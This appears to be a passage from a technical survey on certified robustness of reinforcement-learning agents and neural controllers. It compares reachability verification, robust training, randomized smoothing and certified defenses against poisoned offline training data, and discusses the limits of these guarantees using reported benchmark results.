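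The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. Two navigation controllers both learned by reinforcement learning, but the robust one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other.

The docking controller, also trained with reinforcement learning, must keep the spacecraft's speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulations appeared safe, but CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to the nonlinear speed limit. The safety margin is also small. At the most dangerous corner of the starting set, the speed is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so overestimating the speed by 0.01 m/s is enough to prevent a proof. JuliaReach proved safety when the range of starting velocities was halved.

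The tools can also prove that a controller is unsafe. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took under seven seconds to find that an airplane controller violated its specification.

The networks in the competition had at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The tools solved essentially the same tasks as in 2025 and improved mainly in speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on one double-pendulum task from 40 minutes to 14.

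### If the model is wrong

All these proofs depend on a model of the environment, and small details can change the result. In the competition, three tools proved that a pendulum controller met its specification when it updated its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, modeled the controller as responding continuously, and the same controller failed.

The usual reply is to add a disturbance such as ω at every step to allow for a bounded model error. This makes the proof more realistic but harder to obtain. Suppose the disturbance could push the robot up to 0.05 meters toward the wall at each step. From x = −1, the controller does nothing to correct this, so four pushes are enough for a collision. A controller that also backed up by half the overshoot would be safe, since the robot could get no farther than −0.55 in the next step.

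Someone still has to justify the limit on the disturbance. If the limit is too small, the proof does not apply to the real system, and if it is too large, there may be no proof. For environments with random disturbances, *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) estimates the probability that the system settles at its target. This method is still difficult to scale to many state variables.

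If no reliable equations describe the system's motion, engineers can train a network to predict it, and the verifier can then bound this network together with the controller. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) develops reachability methods for learned dynamics and controllers. But such a proof applies to the learned model, which may be wrong about unfamiliar situations, as the world model of Seo and colleagues was. A guarantee for the real system would also need a bound on the model's error throughout the region where the system operates.

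### Cameras and other complex sensors

The verifier also needs a model of what the controller observes. For the quadrotor's lidar, this was a short formula. At height y above the ground and tilt θ, a beam at angle φ measures y/cos(θ − φ), up to 5 meters. A camera image also depends on lighting, weather and the appearance of every visible object, and nobody has a comparable formula for one. Yang and colleagues leave images to future work, and Everett and colleagues say that real safety-critical systems will need realistic models of perception.

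One solution is to train a network to generate the image the camera would capture in each state. The verifier can then include this network in the loop, but the proof covers only the images the network can produce. If it never generates images with glare, the controller could still fail when there is glare.

Alternatively, one can leave out the image and bound the error in the camera network's estimate of the state. This bound plays the same role as the sensor error ν. The calculation is much simpler, but the bound usually comes from test data and may not hold in unfamiliar conditions, as the ATOM-CBF experiments showed.

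### Safety and reward

The competition's specifications concern safety or reaching a goal, and proving either doesn't establish how much reward the agent collects. A robot that never moves can be safe but collect no reward, and an agent that reaches its goal could do so just before the deadline or use far more fuel than necessary.

For some tasks, the same proofs also limit the loss of reward. If the cost at each step is at most V(x), a Lyapunov certificate limits the total cost to V(x₀)/κ, because V shrinks by at least a fraction κ at each step. In the two-coordinate example, starting where V = 1 with κ = 0.1, the total cost is at most 10. The actual total is about 5.3, because V shrinks by 19% per step.

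If the reward is a known function of the state and action, adding up the lowest possible reward in each reachable set also gives a lower bound on the return. This bound may be too pessimistic, because the worst states at successive steps need not lie on the same trajectory. Both methods suit tasks such as balancing or docking, where engineers can write equations for the motion and the reward. For a game such as Pong, the verifier would also need a model of how the game works and how each state appears on the screen.

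## What a guarantee costs in performance and computing time

A guarantee can make an agent worse at its task or slower to act. CARRL lost more than a third of the normal score in two Atari games, and the smoothed Q-function of Wu and colleagues averages Q-values over 10,000 noisy copies of each observation. Both methods leave the trained network unchanged. Other researchers train the network to be easier to certify, and their results show how much this can reduce the performance loss and computing time.

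### Why ordinary agents get few certificates

An action can be certified only if its Q-value stays higher than all the others under every allowed perturbation, and in many states it is only slightly higher even without one. Suppose an agent will collect a reward of 1 in ten steps, and a wrong move now would delay this by two steps. At a discount of 0.99, the best action is worth 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, and the wrong move 0.99¹², or 0.886. A perturbation that lowers the first value and raises the second by just over 0.009 each reverses their order. Training a classifier usually keeps widening the gap between the right label's score and the rest, but Q-learning is meant to produce accurate values, so its objective doesn't favor a gap wider than the true 0.018.

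Loose bounds add to the problem because even a stable action goes uncertified if bound propagation gives each Q-value a range much wider than the gap between the actions' Q-values. Training can help by widening these gaps or by making the network's outputs, and the bounds on them, less sensitive to the input.

### Training on worst-case bounds

Zhang and colleagues do both by adding a penalty to the usual Q-learning loss. For a state s with top action a*, the penalty is

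max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

where c is a small positive constant. The inner maximum is the furthest that any perturbation can put another action ahead of a*. Once a* leads by at least c throughout the set, the penalty stops falling. The exact maximum is hard to compute, so training minimizes an upper bound on it from bound propagation, which takes a few times as long as an ordinary pass through the network. For continuous actions, the penalty measures how far a perturbation can move the average action.

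This penalty treats a harmless change of action like a disastrous one. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, weight each change by what it would cost. Their method, RADIAL, produced some of the agents that Wu and colleagues tested. It minimizes κL_nom + (1 − κ)L_adv, where L_nom is the ordinary loss, κ sets the balance, and

L_adv = sum over actions y of D(y) · max(0, Q_u(y) − Q_l(a) + D(y)/2)

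Here a is the action taken, Q_u and Q_l are upper and lower bounds on the Q-value over the perturbation set, and D(y) is how much lower action y's value is than a's at the unperturbed state, or zero if it is not lower.

For the robot approaching an obstacle, going straight is worth 0.7 and the detour 0.5, so D is 0.2. The detour's upper bound is 0.55 and the lower bound for going straight is −0.2, so the penalty is 0.2 × (0.55 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.17. If the robot could also reverse, and reversing were always worth −0.5, D would be 1.2 and the penalty would be 1.2 × (−0.5 + 0.2 + 0.6) = 0.36. This penalty is larger, even though the ranges for reversing and going straight don't overlap, because confusing these two actions would lose more value.

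Oikarinen and colleagues compared agents on four Atari games. The certificates in the table cover changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel.

| Game | Ordinary network, no attack | Zhang's penalty, no attack | RADIAL, no attack | Zhang's penalty, actions certified | RADIAL, actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1,325.5 | 1,237.6 | 1,349.5 | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 30.0 | 33.2 | 100% | 99.8% |
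| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% | 89.4% |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 | 45,870 | 44,495 | 60.2% | 99.4% |

RADIAL's largest loss of normal reward was about 2%, in Freeway, so certifying most actions reduced reward very little on these games. Training took 17 hours, including the ordinary training that comes first, compared with 35 hours for Zhang's penalty, partly because RADIAL uses plain interval bounds, which take less computation. Once trained, either agent chooses its actions as quickly as an ordinary one.

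An agent with a high certification rate can still earn little reward under attack. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 5/255, RADIAL scored 21 in Pong, while the agent with Zhang's penalty scored −19.75 despite having a certificate for every action at 1/255. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore propose another measure, the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, they use the bounds to find every action an attack might cause and make the agent take the one with the lowest Q-value. This needs one run instead of a search over all trajectories, but it gives an estimate, because the worst action at one step may not lead to the lowest total reward. In a small test on Freeway, it matched an exhaustive search at three perturbation sizes. At two others, it matched in 37 of 40 episodes and overestimated the worst-case reward in the remaining three.

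Oikarinen and colleagues also decline to call RADIAL a "certified defense". This is the usual name for training on such bounds, but they consider it misleading because the training provides no certificates for unseen data. An agent can still compute a certificate for each new observation while it runs, as CARRL computes its bounds, but the proof is not guaranteed to succeed, and in Pong it failed for about one action in ten.

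### Tasks where robust training costs more

Results outside Atari are mixed. ProcGen is a collection of games with randomly generated levels, so researchers can test agents on unseen levels.

| Game | Levels | Ordinary training | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | Training | 30.20 | 28.03 |
| FruitBot | All levels | 26.09 | 26.08 |
| CoinRun | Training | 8.31 | 7.12 |
| CoinRun | All levels | 6.65 | 6.66 |
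| Jumper | Training | 8.69 | 6.59 |
| Jumper | All levels | 4.22 | 3.85 |

Agents trained with RADIAL scored up to a quarter lower than ordinary agents on the 200 training levels, but the gap was much smaller on the full range of levels. Part of the ordinary agents' advantage may have come from memorizing the training levels. If so, robust training reduced useful skill by less than the gap in training scores.

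In Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the ordinary agent earned a reward of 5,566, RADIAL 4,724 and the agent with Zhang's penalty 4,175. But the penalty raised a simulated humanoid's reward without an attack from 5,271 to 6,401. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robustness objective can help in tasks with many state variables. Simply training on attacked inputs lowered the reward far more. A hopping robot trained with attacks at half of its steps earned 174 without an attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training.

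Such training can also go too far. On a screen, a change of one brightness level rarely means the game is in a different state, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring it. But the robot approaching an obstacle needs different actions at different distances, so training it until a single action can be certified across those distances would make its policy worse.

### Smoothing an agent that has not trained with noise

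Randomized smoothing can lower reward much more. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) smoothed trained agents without further training and averaged their scaled rewards over Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. Without an attack, smoothing lowered the average from 1.00 to 0.42 for an ordinary agent and from 0.93 to 0.31 for RADIAL. In Pong, every smoothed agent scored −20.8 or −21. In Freeway, four agents with different training all averaged 22.2 once smoothed, which suggests that the noise made them behave almost identically. Smoothing lowered reward less for policy networks controlling two simulated robots, where an ordinary agent's average fell only from 0.87 to 0.78.

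These agents also had few certificates. With 100 noisy copies per decision, the CROP formula gave a radius of zero in seven of nine combinations of agent and game. The cause is the sampling margin, which at 95% confidence is √(ln 20/200), or 12.2% of the range of Q-values, so the top action needs a lead of more than 24.5% of the range. With the 10,000 copies that Wu and colleagues used, a lead of 2.4% is enough. Sun and colleagues consider 10,000 copies impractical. An Atari agent that chooses 15 actions per second would need 150,000 network evaluations per second.

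One of the two positive radii, 0.0615, belonged to a smoothed Pong agent with Zhang's penalty, which lost every point. The certificate was still correct, because it guarantees only that small perturbations do not change the agent's action.

### S-DQN and S-PPO

Sun and colleagues recovered most of the lost reward by training with the noise. Their method for discrete actions, S-DQN, puts a second network, a denoiser D, in front of a trained Q-network and trains only the denoiser. For a state s and its noisy copy s̃, the loss is

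λ₁ · ‖D(s̃) − s‖²/N + λ₂ · H(r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(D(s̃), a))

where N is the number of inputs and H grows like a square for small errors and linearly for large ones. The first term rewards the denoiser for restoring the original frame. The second rewards it for preserving what the Q-network needs to estimate future reward, even if the picture is imperfect.

S-DQN chooses actions by vote instead of averaging Q-values. Each noisy copy counts as one vote for the action with the highest Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the most votes. The vote shares replace the class probabilities in Cohen and colleagues' formula, so a narrow lead in Q-value no longer matters as long as the same action leads in most copies. Voting also removes the need to estimate the Q-network's range. Sun and colleagues argue that CROP's radius is too large when this estimate is too narrow, but clipping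 the Q-values to the estimated range prevents this.

Without an attack, S-DQN's scaled reward was 0.99 with an ordinary Q-network and 0.93 with a RADIAL network, the same as RADIAL alone. Under an attack that could change each pixel by 5% of its range, the reward was 0.74 for S-DQN with RADIAL and 0.21 for RADIAL alone. These averages cover only five episodes per game. Training S-DQN took about 12 hours, but it also needs a trained Q-network to start from.

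Sun and colleagues also found that standard attacks make smoothed agents look more robust than they are, because the search for a perturbation leaves out the smoothing noise. In Freeway, a standard attack lowered S-DQN's score from 34.0 to 32.0, while an attack that added noise during its search lowered it to 6.6. The S-DQN results above use the stronger attack.

With 100 copies, the RADIAL version of S-DQN had a certified radius of 0.104 in Pong, 0.113 in Freeway and 0.058 in RoadRunner. These are close to the maximum for 100 copies, because the sampling margin limits the radius to 1.16σ even if every copy leads to the same action. That is 0.116 in Pong and Freeway and 0.058 in RoadRunner. Binomial limits would raise the maximum to about 1.89σ with the same 100 copies.

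The radii are still tiny compared with the attacks. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 frame by 5% of its range gives a perturbation of length 4.2, about 40 times the certified radius in Pong. S-DQN performs well under such attacks in experiments, but its certificates do not cover them.

The reported bounds on return depend even more on sampling. Sun and colleagues allow a perturbation of up to 0.005 at each of 2,500 steps, a total ℓ2 budget of 0.25, and play 1,000 episodes with noise but no attack. In Pong, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound on the median return depends on the worst 0.6% of these episodes, or about six of the 1,000. The RADIAL version is guaranteed 18 points, while every earlier smoothed agent is guaranteed only −21. In RoadRunner, the standard deviation is 0.05, so the budget is five standard deviations and the bound depends on a return that only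 about one episode in 3.5 million falls below. A thousand episodes are too few to estimate that return, so the reported guarantee of 14,001 lacks statistical support. Establishing it at 95% confidence would take about ten million episodes.

S-PPO applies the same idea to continuous actions. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common algorithm for training policy networks, and S-PPO runs it on a smoothed policy that takes the median of the actions proposed for several noisy copies. In Walker, a simulated walking robot, S-PPO with Zhang's penalty scored 4,566 without an attack, compared with 4,301 for ordinary PPO. Its guaranteed median return was 4,420 for perturbations of up to 0.01 per step. Almost no performance is lost here, but the guarantee covers only very small changes. The attacks in the same paper could shift each of Walker's 17 inputs by 0.075, which gives a perturbation with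 a total length of 0.31.

### CAMP and a substitute for the certified radius

Neither S-DQN nor S-PPO trains directly for a larger radius. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, try to do this for policy smoothing. The usual certificate bounds the average return for a given budget, so finding the largest budget that still guarantees a return of ξ requires a search. Wang and colleagues get a formula by keeping only the first term of the bound. If r₁ is the lowest return among the sampled episodes and P₁ a lower limit on the probability of reaching it, an attack with budget τ leaves an average return of at least r₁Φ(Φ⁻¹(P₁) − τ/σ). Setting this equal to ξ gives

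τ = σ[Φ⁻¹(P₁) − Φ⁻¹(ξ/r₁)]

For example, if r₁ = 100, P₁ = 0.988 and σ = 0.4, the agent is guaranteed an average return of at least 80 under any total perturbation up to 0.57. The formula is weaker than the full certificate because it cannot guarantee more than r₁, but it shows how the radius depends on the policy.

Gradient-based training still cannot use this formula, because r₁ and P₁ come from sampled episodes. Wang and colleagues reason that an attack lowers the return by causing wrong actions at individual steps. They therefore train on the gap between the two highest Q-values, with the penalty

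λ · max(0, η − [Q(s + noise, a₁) − Q(s + noise, a₂)])

where a₁ is the top action, a₂ the runner-up, η the desired gap and λ the weight of the penalty. On its own, this makes the network overestimate Q-values. CAMP therefore trains a second, reference network in the ordinary way. The main network learns to prefer the same actions as the reference network, but with wider gaps. The penalty applies only where the reference network agrees that a₁ is better.

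The main network's outputs then no longer estimate reward. This does not affect policy smoothing, which uses only observed returns. But CARRL's sub-optimality certificate would mean little for such a network, since a wide gap might reflect the training penalty rather than a real difference in reward.

Wang and colleagues compared CAMP with ordinary training on noisy observations, using the same noise and certification method for both. In one cartpole setting, CAMP doubled the guaranteed average return for budgets from 0.2 to 1.0. It also did much better in highway driving, but the gains in Pong, Freeway and BankHeist were smaller. When trained without noise, CAMP lost little or no performance. The largest loss was in cartpole, where it scored 195.8 instead of 199.5. Training time roughly doubled on five of the six tasks, for example from 7.0 to 13.8 GPU hours in highway driving, so some of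 CAMP's advantage could come from the extra training.

CAMP did not make every action stable. Over 10,000 games of cartpole, the smallest gap between the top two values was zero for ordinary training and at most 0.0002 for CAMP. Even if the network's outputs covered a range of only 1, a gap of 0.0002 would give a radius of about 0.0002 at σ = 0.8. CAMP's higher guaranteed return therefore probably comes from playing better with noise throughout the episode.

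### When the certified policy is not the one in use

If a smoothed policy performs too badly, engineers may certify it but deploy the original policy. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, did this for four simulated robots that share one policy and must reach their goals on an eight-by-eight grid. Each robot sees only the cells around it, so one wrong move can block the others.

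Ahmed trained the policy with attacked inputs and a version of Zhang's penalty, then in some cases added a term that rewards a large certified radius. "Worst attack" in the table is the lowest success rate across 21 attack and noise settings.

| Training | Success, no attack | Success, worst attack | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Attacked inputs and penalty | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
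| The same, plus radius term during training | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| The same, with radius term added afterward | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The radii are for smoothed versions of these policies, not the originals used to measure the success rates. Without an attack, smoothing with σ = 0.10 lowered every policy's success rate to about 65%. Ahmed therefore deploys the unsmoothed policy and uses the radius only as a sign of how smoothly that policy responds to its inputs.

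The certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of an observation, not to the deployed policy, which may act differently. The last row of the table also shows that a large radius does not reliably indicate a good policy. The policy with the largest radius had learned from states that another policy visited, and it failed when its own actions led to different states.

Without a certificate, the evidence that the deployed policy is robust depends on the choice of attack. A single-step attack with a limit of 0.2 reduced the ordinary policy to 2.5%. With the same limit, an attack with ten steps and five random starts, which is normally stronger, left it at 72.5%. A better attack could also lower the robust policy's 77.5%.

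S-DQN's certified radii apply to an agent that acts on a vote, but its bounds on return apply to one that acts on a single noisy copy at each step. Neither certificate automatically holds for the other agent. Policy smoothing and CAMP avoid this mismatch as long as the deployed agent adds the same noise as in the certification runs.

### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

Sampling takes much less computing time if a guarantee only has to hold on average. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the usual certificate with a quick proxy test, such as whether the network's highest score for a noisy input exceeds a threshold. They calibrate the threshold so that at most a fraction α of future inputs pass this test even though an attack has changed their label.

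The calibration uses noisy, unattacked inputs, so the threshold must be stricter to allow for attacks. For perturbations of length up to r, one version of the method requires an error rate of at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ) during calibration. With α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7%.

The table compares the methods on ImageNet at these settings. Each total includes the 50 network evaluations used to choose the label.

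| Method | Images approved | Network evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if it rejects the image | 72.4% | 829 |

These savings would help an agent a lot, but the guarantee suits it poorly because, as with other conformal guarantees, one wrong action can lead to states that the calibration did not cover.

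Although steps are correlated, the expected share of false approvals over many steps would still be at most 5% if every state came from the right distribution. But this allows up to 50 false approvals on average in a 1,000-step episode, and they may occur together. In an 80-frame rally of Pong, 5% is four frames, which could be the four in which the ball reaches the paddle.

Setting α to 0.005% could keep the chance of any false approval in a 1,000-step episode below 5%, because the risks of all the steps would add up to at most 5%. At the same r and σ, this version of the method would need about 66,000 calibration states, each from a separate episode to avoid correlation. Calibrating on whole episodes, as Ren and colleagues do for robots that ask for help, would fit the problem better. A proxy with an average guarantee better suits an agent that can recover from occasional mistakes, or the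 task of deciding when to run a stricter certificate.

### A comparison on equal terms

The published results do not show which approach gives the best guarantee for its cost, because each paper limits the adversary differently.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Limit in the guarantee | Limit in the attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | Individual actions | 1/255 per pixel | Up to 5/255 per pixel |
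| S-DQN | Median return | Length 0.005 per step | Up to 0.05 per pixel |
| CAMP | Average return | Total length over the episode | Total length over the episode |

CAMP's experiments come closest to a fair test because they use the same tasks, noise and type of limit for the guarantees and the attacks. But they include neither RADIAL nor S-DQN, and CAMP had more computing time than its baselines.

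A decisive comparison would run all the methods on the same tasks, with the same perturbation set at every step and the same budget for training and computation. It would report three returns for the policy that engineers would deploy: the average without an attack, the average under the strongest attack designed against that policy, and the guaranteed minimum average. It would also report the time per decision and the number of episodes used to compute each guarantee. Training should be repeated several times because results can vary greatly between runs.

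The difference between an ordinary agent's return and the certified agent's return, both without an attack, would then show how much performance is lost to the guarantee. The difference between the certified agent's return under attack and its guaranteed return would show how far better proofs could raise the guarantee or stronger attacks could lower the return. If both differences stayed small for perturbations as large as real sensor errors, an agent could be certified against those errors with little loss of performance.

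## Whether the guarantee covers the disturbances agents meet

A certificate applies only to the disturbances in its perturbation set, and most sets in this literature contain small changes to the observation. Certificates from 2026, such as the utility bounds of Li and colleagues, still limit disturbances in this way. If the disturbances that harm agents mostly lie outside the set, a certified agent could require more resources than an ordinary one without being safer.

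### The case against small perturbation sets

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently offer more of an appearance of security than actual security. Because a misclassified or altered input can also receive a certificate, they conclude that a defender can rely only on the absence of one.

The robot approaching an obstacle shows how far this carries over to agents. Its network rates going straight above the detour at any distance over about 0.93. If the sensor reads 1.5 and ε is 0.5, the true distance should lie between 1.0 and 2.0, so going straight is certified. Now suppose the true distance was 0.8 and an attacker changed the reading to 1.5. The robot still goes straight with a certificate, although this is worth 0.1 and the detour 0.48. The proof is correct, but it covers changes of up to 0.5 and the attacker changed the reading by 0.7. Had the attacker stayed within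 0.5, the certificate would have proved that the robot was acting as it would have with an accurate reading. A certificate is therefore useful to an agent if someone can justify ε.

A missing certificate is less useful to an agent than Cullen and colleagues suggest, because a changed action often does little harm. CARRL's sub-optimality certificate is more informative because it limits how much value the agent could lose through its choice of action. Bounds on return also avoid part of the criticism. A policy that always takes the same action gets an action certificate at every step, but a bound on its return would be low if the policy performs badly.

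Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers who can read the certificates learn where to look for adversarial examples, so only trusted users should see them. When attacking an agent, such an attacker could save its perturbation budget for steps with a small certified radius. Policy smoothing's bound already covers this attack, because it holds against adversaries that plan over the whole episode.

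The criticism of ε itself is harder to answer. Engineers can derive ε from a physical sensor's measured errors, but they have to guess it for an attacker. Work on image classifiers usually justifies a small ε by saying that a person would notice a larger change, but often nobody is watching an autonomous agent's camera feed. An attacker who can alter every pixel slightly can probably also alter some of them a lot.

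The disturbances a certificate covers also depend on its norm. Cullen and colleagues give a conversion between norms, under which an ℓ2 radius of r in d dimensions covers a simultaneous change of at most r/√d in every input. S-DQN's radius of 0.104 in Pong therefore allows every pixel of an 84-by-84 frame to change by about a third of one brightness level. Norm-based certificates cover shifts and rotations even less well. If Pong's paddle is 150 levels brighter than the background, moving the picture by one pixel changes the pixels along the paddle's edge by 150 levels, while the certificates for Atari agents trained on worst-case bounds allow a change of only one level.

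### A narrow guarantee as one layer of several

Cullen and colleagues accept that a narrow certificate can improve security without making it complete, but they worry that users who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections.

That is an objection to how people describe certificates, and clearly stating the perturbation set would answer much of it. A certificate can cover small changes that an out-of-distribution monitor would miss, while the monitor is meant to catch large ones. Neither covers changes that are slightly too large for the certificate and too subtle for the monitor. The two safeguards also have to be independent enough that adding one does not weaken the agent elsewhere, but training an agent to be certifiable changes its behavior on all inputs, including those outside the perturbation set.

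### Atari agents under natural changes

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested for this kind of weakening by making simple changes to Atari frames, such as rotating the picture by a degree or two, shifting it by a pixel, blurring it or adjusting its brightness and contrast. These changes require no knowledge of the agent's network. For comparison, Korkmaz used a targeted attack that searches for the smallest change to a frame that makes the agent prefer another action.

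The table gives the share of the score that ordinary agents lost, where 100% means falling to the lowest possible score. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Game | Targeted attack | Brightness and contrast | Rotation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 98.2% | 96.6% | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| JamesBond | 45.1% | 91.3% | 63.5% | 86.5% |
| Pong | 99.5% | 100% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Riverraid | 92.8% | 95.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
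| TimePilot | 56.7% | 66.3% | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The rotations ranged from 1.4 to 5 degrees and the shifts from one to two pixels. So an agent can fail badly without an adversary. Korkmaz also estimated how different the altered frames would look to a person, using a standard score based on a vision network. Most natural changes scored lower than the targeted attack, though blurring in BankHeist scored higher.

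Korkmaz then tested agents trained on worst-case bounds, using either Zhang's penalty or RADIAL. At the settings in the table, nearly all agents in BankHeist and Pong, including the ordinary ones, lost almost their whole score, so these results do not show which training methods are more robust. In the clearest exception, which favors robust training, blurring lowered the BankHeist score of the agent trained with Zhang's penalty by 0.3% and that of the ordinary agent by 98.3%.

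The case against robust training comes from milder changes. When Korkmaz brightened the frames by between 3.1 and 20 levels, the robustly trained agent lost nearly all of its performance, while the ordinary agent was almost unaffected. Korkmaz argues that targeted attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, so training against them can leave an agent more exposed to changes in its coarse structure. This explanation is incomplete, because robust training also covers tiny coarse changes, such as brightening every pixel by one level, which lies inside the usual perturbation set.

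This weakness probably does not affect every such agent. RADIAL kept a perfect score in Pong under a gradient-based attack that could change each pixel by up to five levels, a range that includes brightening the whole frame by four levels. The evidence on generalization is also mixed. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites Korkmaz's results as showing that certified training limits generalization, but RADIAL and ordinary agents scored almost the same across all levels in two of the three ProcGen games. Korkmaz's results do not contradict any certificate, since the damaging changes lie outside the certified sets, but they show that an engineer who adds robust training has to retest the agent on everything the certificate does not cover.

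### Robot policies under shifts, occlusions and reworded instructions

The same question arises for vision-language-action (VLA) models, the kind of robot policy in the handover tests of Keller and colleagues. Two unrelated methods are both called *RobustVLA*. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to give the same action when an input changes but the task does not, and to tolerate the most harmful small errors in their actions. During training, an algorithm repeatedly picked the type of input change that was doing the most damage. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to adjust a trained model, penalizing it for reacting sharply to the image and for changing its average action too much in one update.

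Both teams used LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The first two columns of success rates come from Guo and colleagues, who started from the model π0. The last two compare RIPT-VLA, an existing reinforcement learning method, with the new post-training.

| Change | π0 | π0, robust training | RIPT-VLA | Robust post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image shifted | 74.6% | 92.7% | 39.5% | 42.1% |
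| Image rotated | 73.3% | 94.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| Colors altered | 61.7% | 69.5% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| Part of the image covered | Not tested | Not tested | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Words replaced | 78.7% | 91.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sentence restructured | 84.7% | 93.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Random noise in the action | 31.4% | 36.0% | 84.7% | 88.5% |

Without disturbances, π0 succeeded in 96.0% of attempts. Rewording the instruction for the same task lowered its success rate by 11 to 17 percentage points, and noise in its actions lowered it far more. Guo and colleagues suggest that a small error takes the robot into situations absent from its training demonstrations, where it makes further errors. An existing defense against visual changes raised success under those changes by only 4 points on average and did not help with other kinds of disturbance. An agent certified against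 small changes in its camera image may therefore gain no protection against a poorly calibrated motor.

On a real robot arm, robust training with 25 demonstrations per task also raised the success rate under disturbances to 65.6 percentage points above π0's. With 100 demonstrations of one task, the rates were 95% with robust training and 65% for π0.

Both defenses are empirical, and neither guarantees anything about untested changes. The results also depend on how strong the tested changes were. For example, π0's success rate with shifted images is 74.6% in one paper and 31.2% in the other.

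Zhang and colleagues prove bounds on how much disturbances can reduce their model's return, but these bounds are not usable as certificates. They contain a factor L^H, where H is the horizon and L limits how much the environment can magnify a small difference in one step. If L is 1.1 and H is 100, this factor is about 13,800. Zhang and colleagues use the bounds to choose the training penalties and do not compute the bounds for any robot.

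Certificates could cover some natural changes. Shifting an image by up to two whole pixels in each direction produces only 25 images, so an agent could run its network on all of them, as Everett and colleagues did for the ball in Pong. Rotation angles vary continuously, so a proof would also have to cover the angles between those tested. A check on reworded instructions could cover a fixed list of paraphrases but not everything a person might say.

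### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also corrupt an agent's training data, which is called poisoning. This is a particular concern in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from recorded episodes that others may have supplied.

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies agents against poisoned training data by voting. It divides the recorded trajectories into groups using a fixed rule, trains a separate policy on each group and takes the action with the most votes. Adding or removing one trajectory affects only one group, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 32 of 50 policies vote to move left and 18 to move right. Adding or removing six trajectories could at most narrow the vote to 26 against 24, so left would still win, but a seventh could produce a tie. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because it removes one and adds another.

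COPA's action certificate assumes a discrete set of actions and a limit on the number of changed trajectories, but each of those trajectories can change by any amount. COPA can also add up votes over the last few steps. This helped in Freeway, where good actions tend to stay the same for a while, but often hurt in Breakout and highway driving. COPA bounds the return by searching all the trajectories that poisoning could cause, so this bound, like CROP-LoRE's, requires a deterministic environment and a fixed starting state.

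Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed these restrictions with differential privacy. They add noise during training so that changing r records can shift the probabilities of the resulting policies only slightly. If returns lie between 0 and b, the average return after poisoning is at least

e^(−ε_DP) · (J − bδ)

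where J is the average return without poisoning, and ε_DP and δ measure how much r changes can shift those probabilities. With a negligible δ, this guarantees at least half of J as long as ε_DP is at most 0.69. The bound also covers random environments and continuous actions.

In Freeway, Liu and colleagues guaranteed at least half the return with 7.17% of the data poisoned, or 70 of 976 trajectories. They report 0.008% for COPA, which is less than one of these trajectories, so the two percentages probably refer to datasets of different sizes. Comparing action certificates at similar rewards is fairer. In Freeway, Liu and colleagues' method tolerated an average of 58.7 changed trajectories per decision, compared with 10.1 for COPA. In Breakout, the averages were 7.6 and 6.6. The noise used for protection lowered the Freeway agent's score from 20.1 to 16.6.

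The return guarantee concerns an average over repeated training runs, so it does not apply to any single trained network. Liu and colleagues estimated this average from 500 episodes, ten from each of 50 trained networks. Their sampling margin of 8.7 percentage points assumes that all 500 episodes are independent. If each network's ten episodes were nearly identical, the margin would have to be about 27.6 points.

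Some tasks may resist poisoning without any defense. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) considers attackers who alter only the rewards during training, in environments where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. It gives a test for whether an attacker can force a chosen policy while keeping the total change to the rewards growing more slowly than the length of training. In experiments, a linear approximation of other environments also predicted whether attacks would succeed.

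### Disturbed actions and corrupted messages

Reachability proofs cover disturbances to an agent's motion if engineers have a model of the environment and a bound on the disturbance. Mu and colleagues certify the return when an adversary can replace a limited number of actions. *CORE-RL* (2026) tests agents statistically, without access to their internals. It disturbs states and actions within fixed bounds, runs 10,000 episodes per setting and computes an upper confidence limit on the failure rate. The agent passes if that limit is below 5%.

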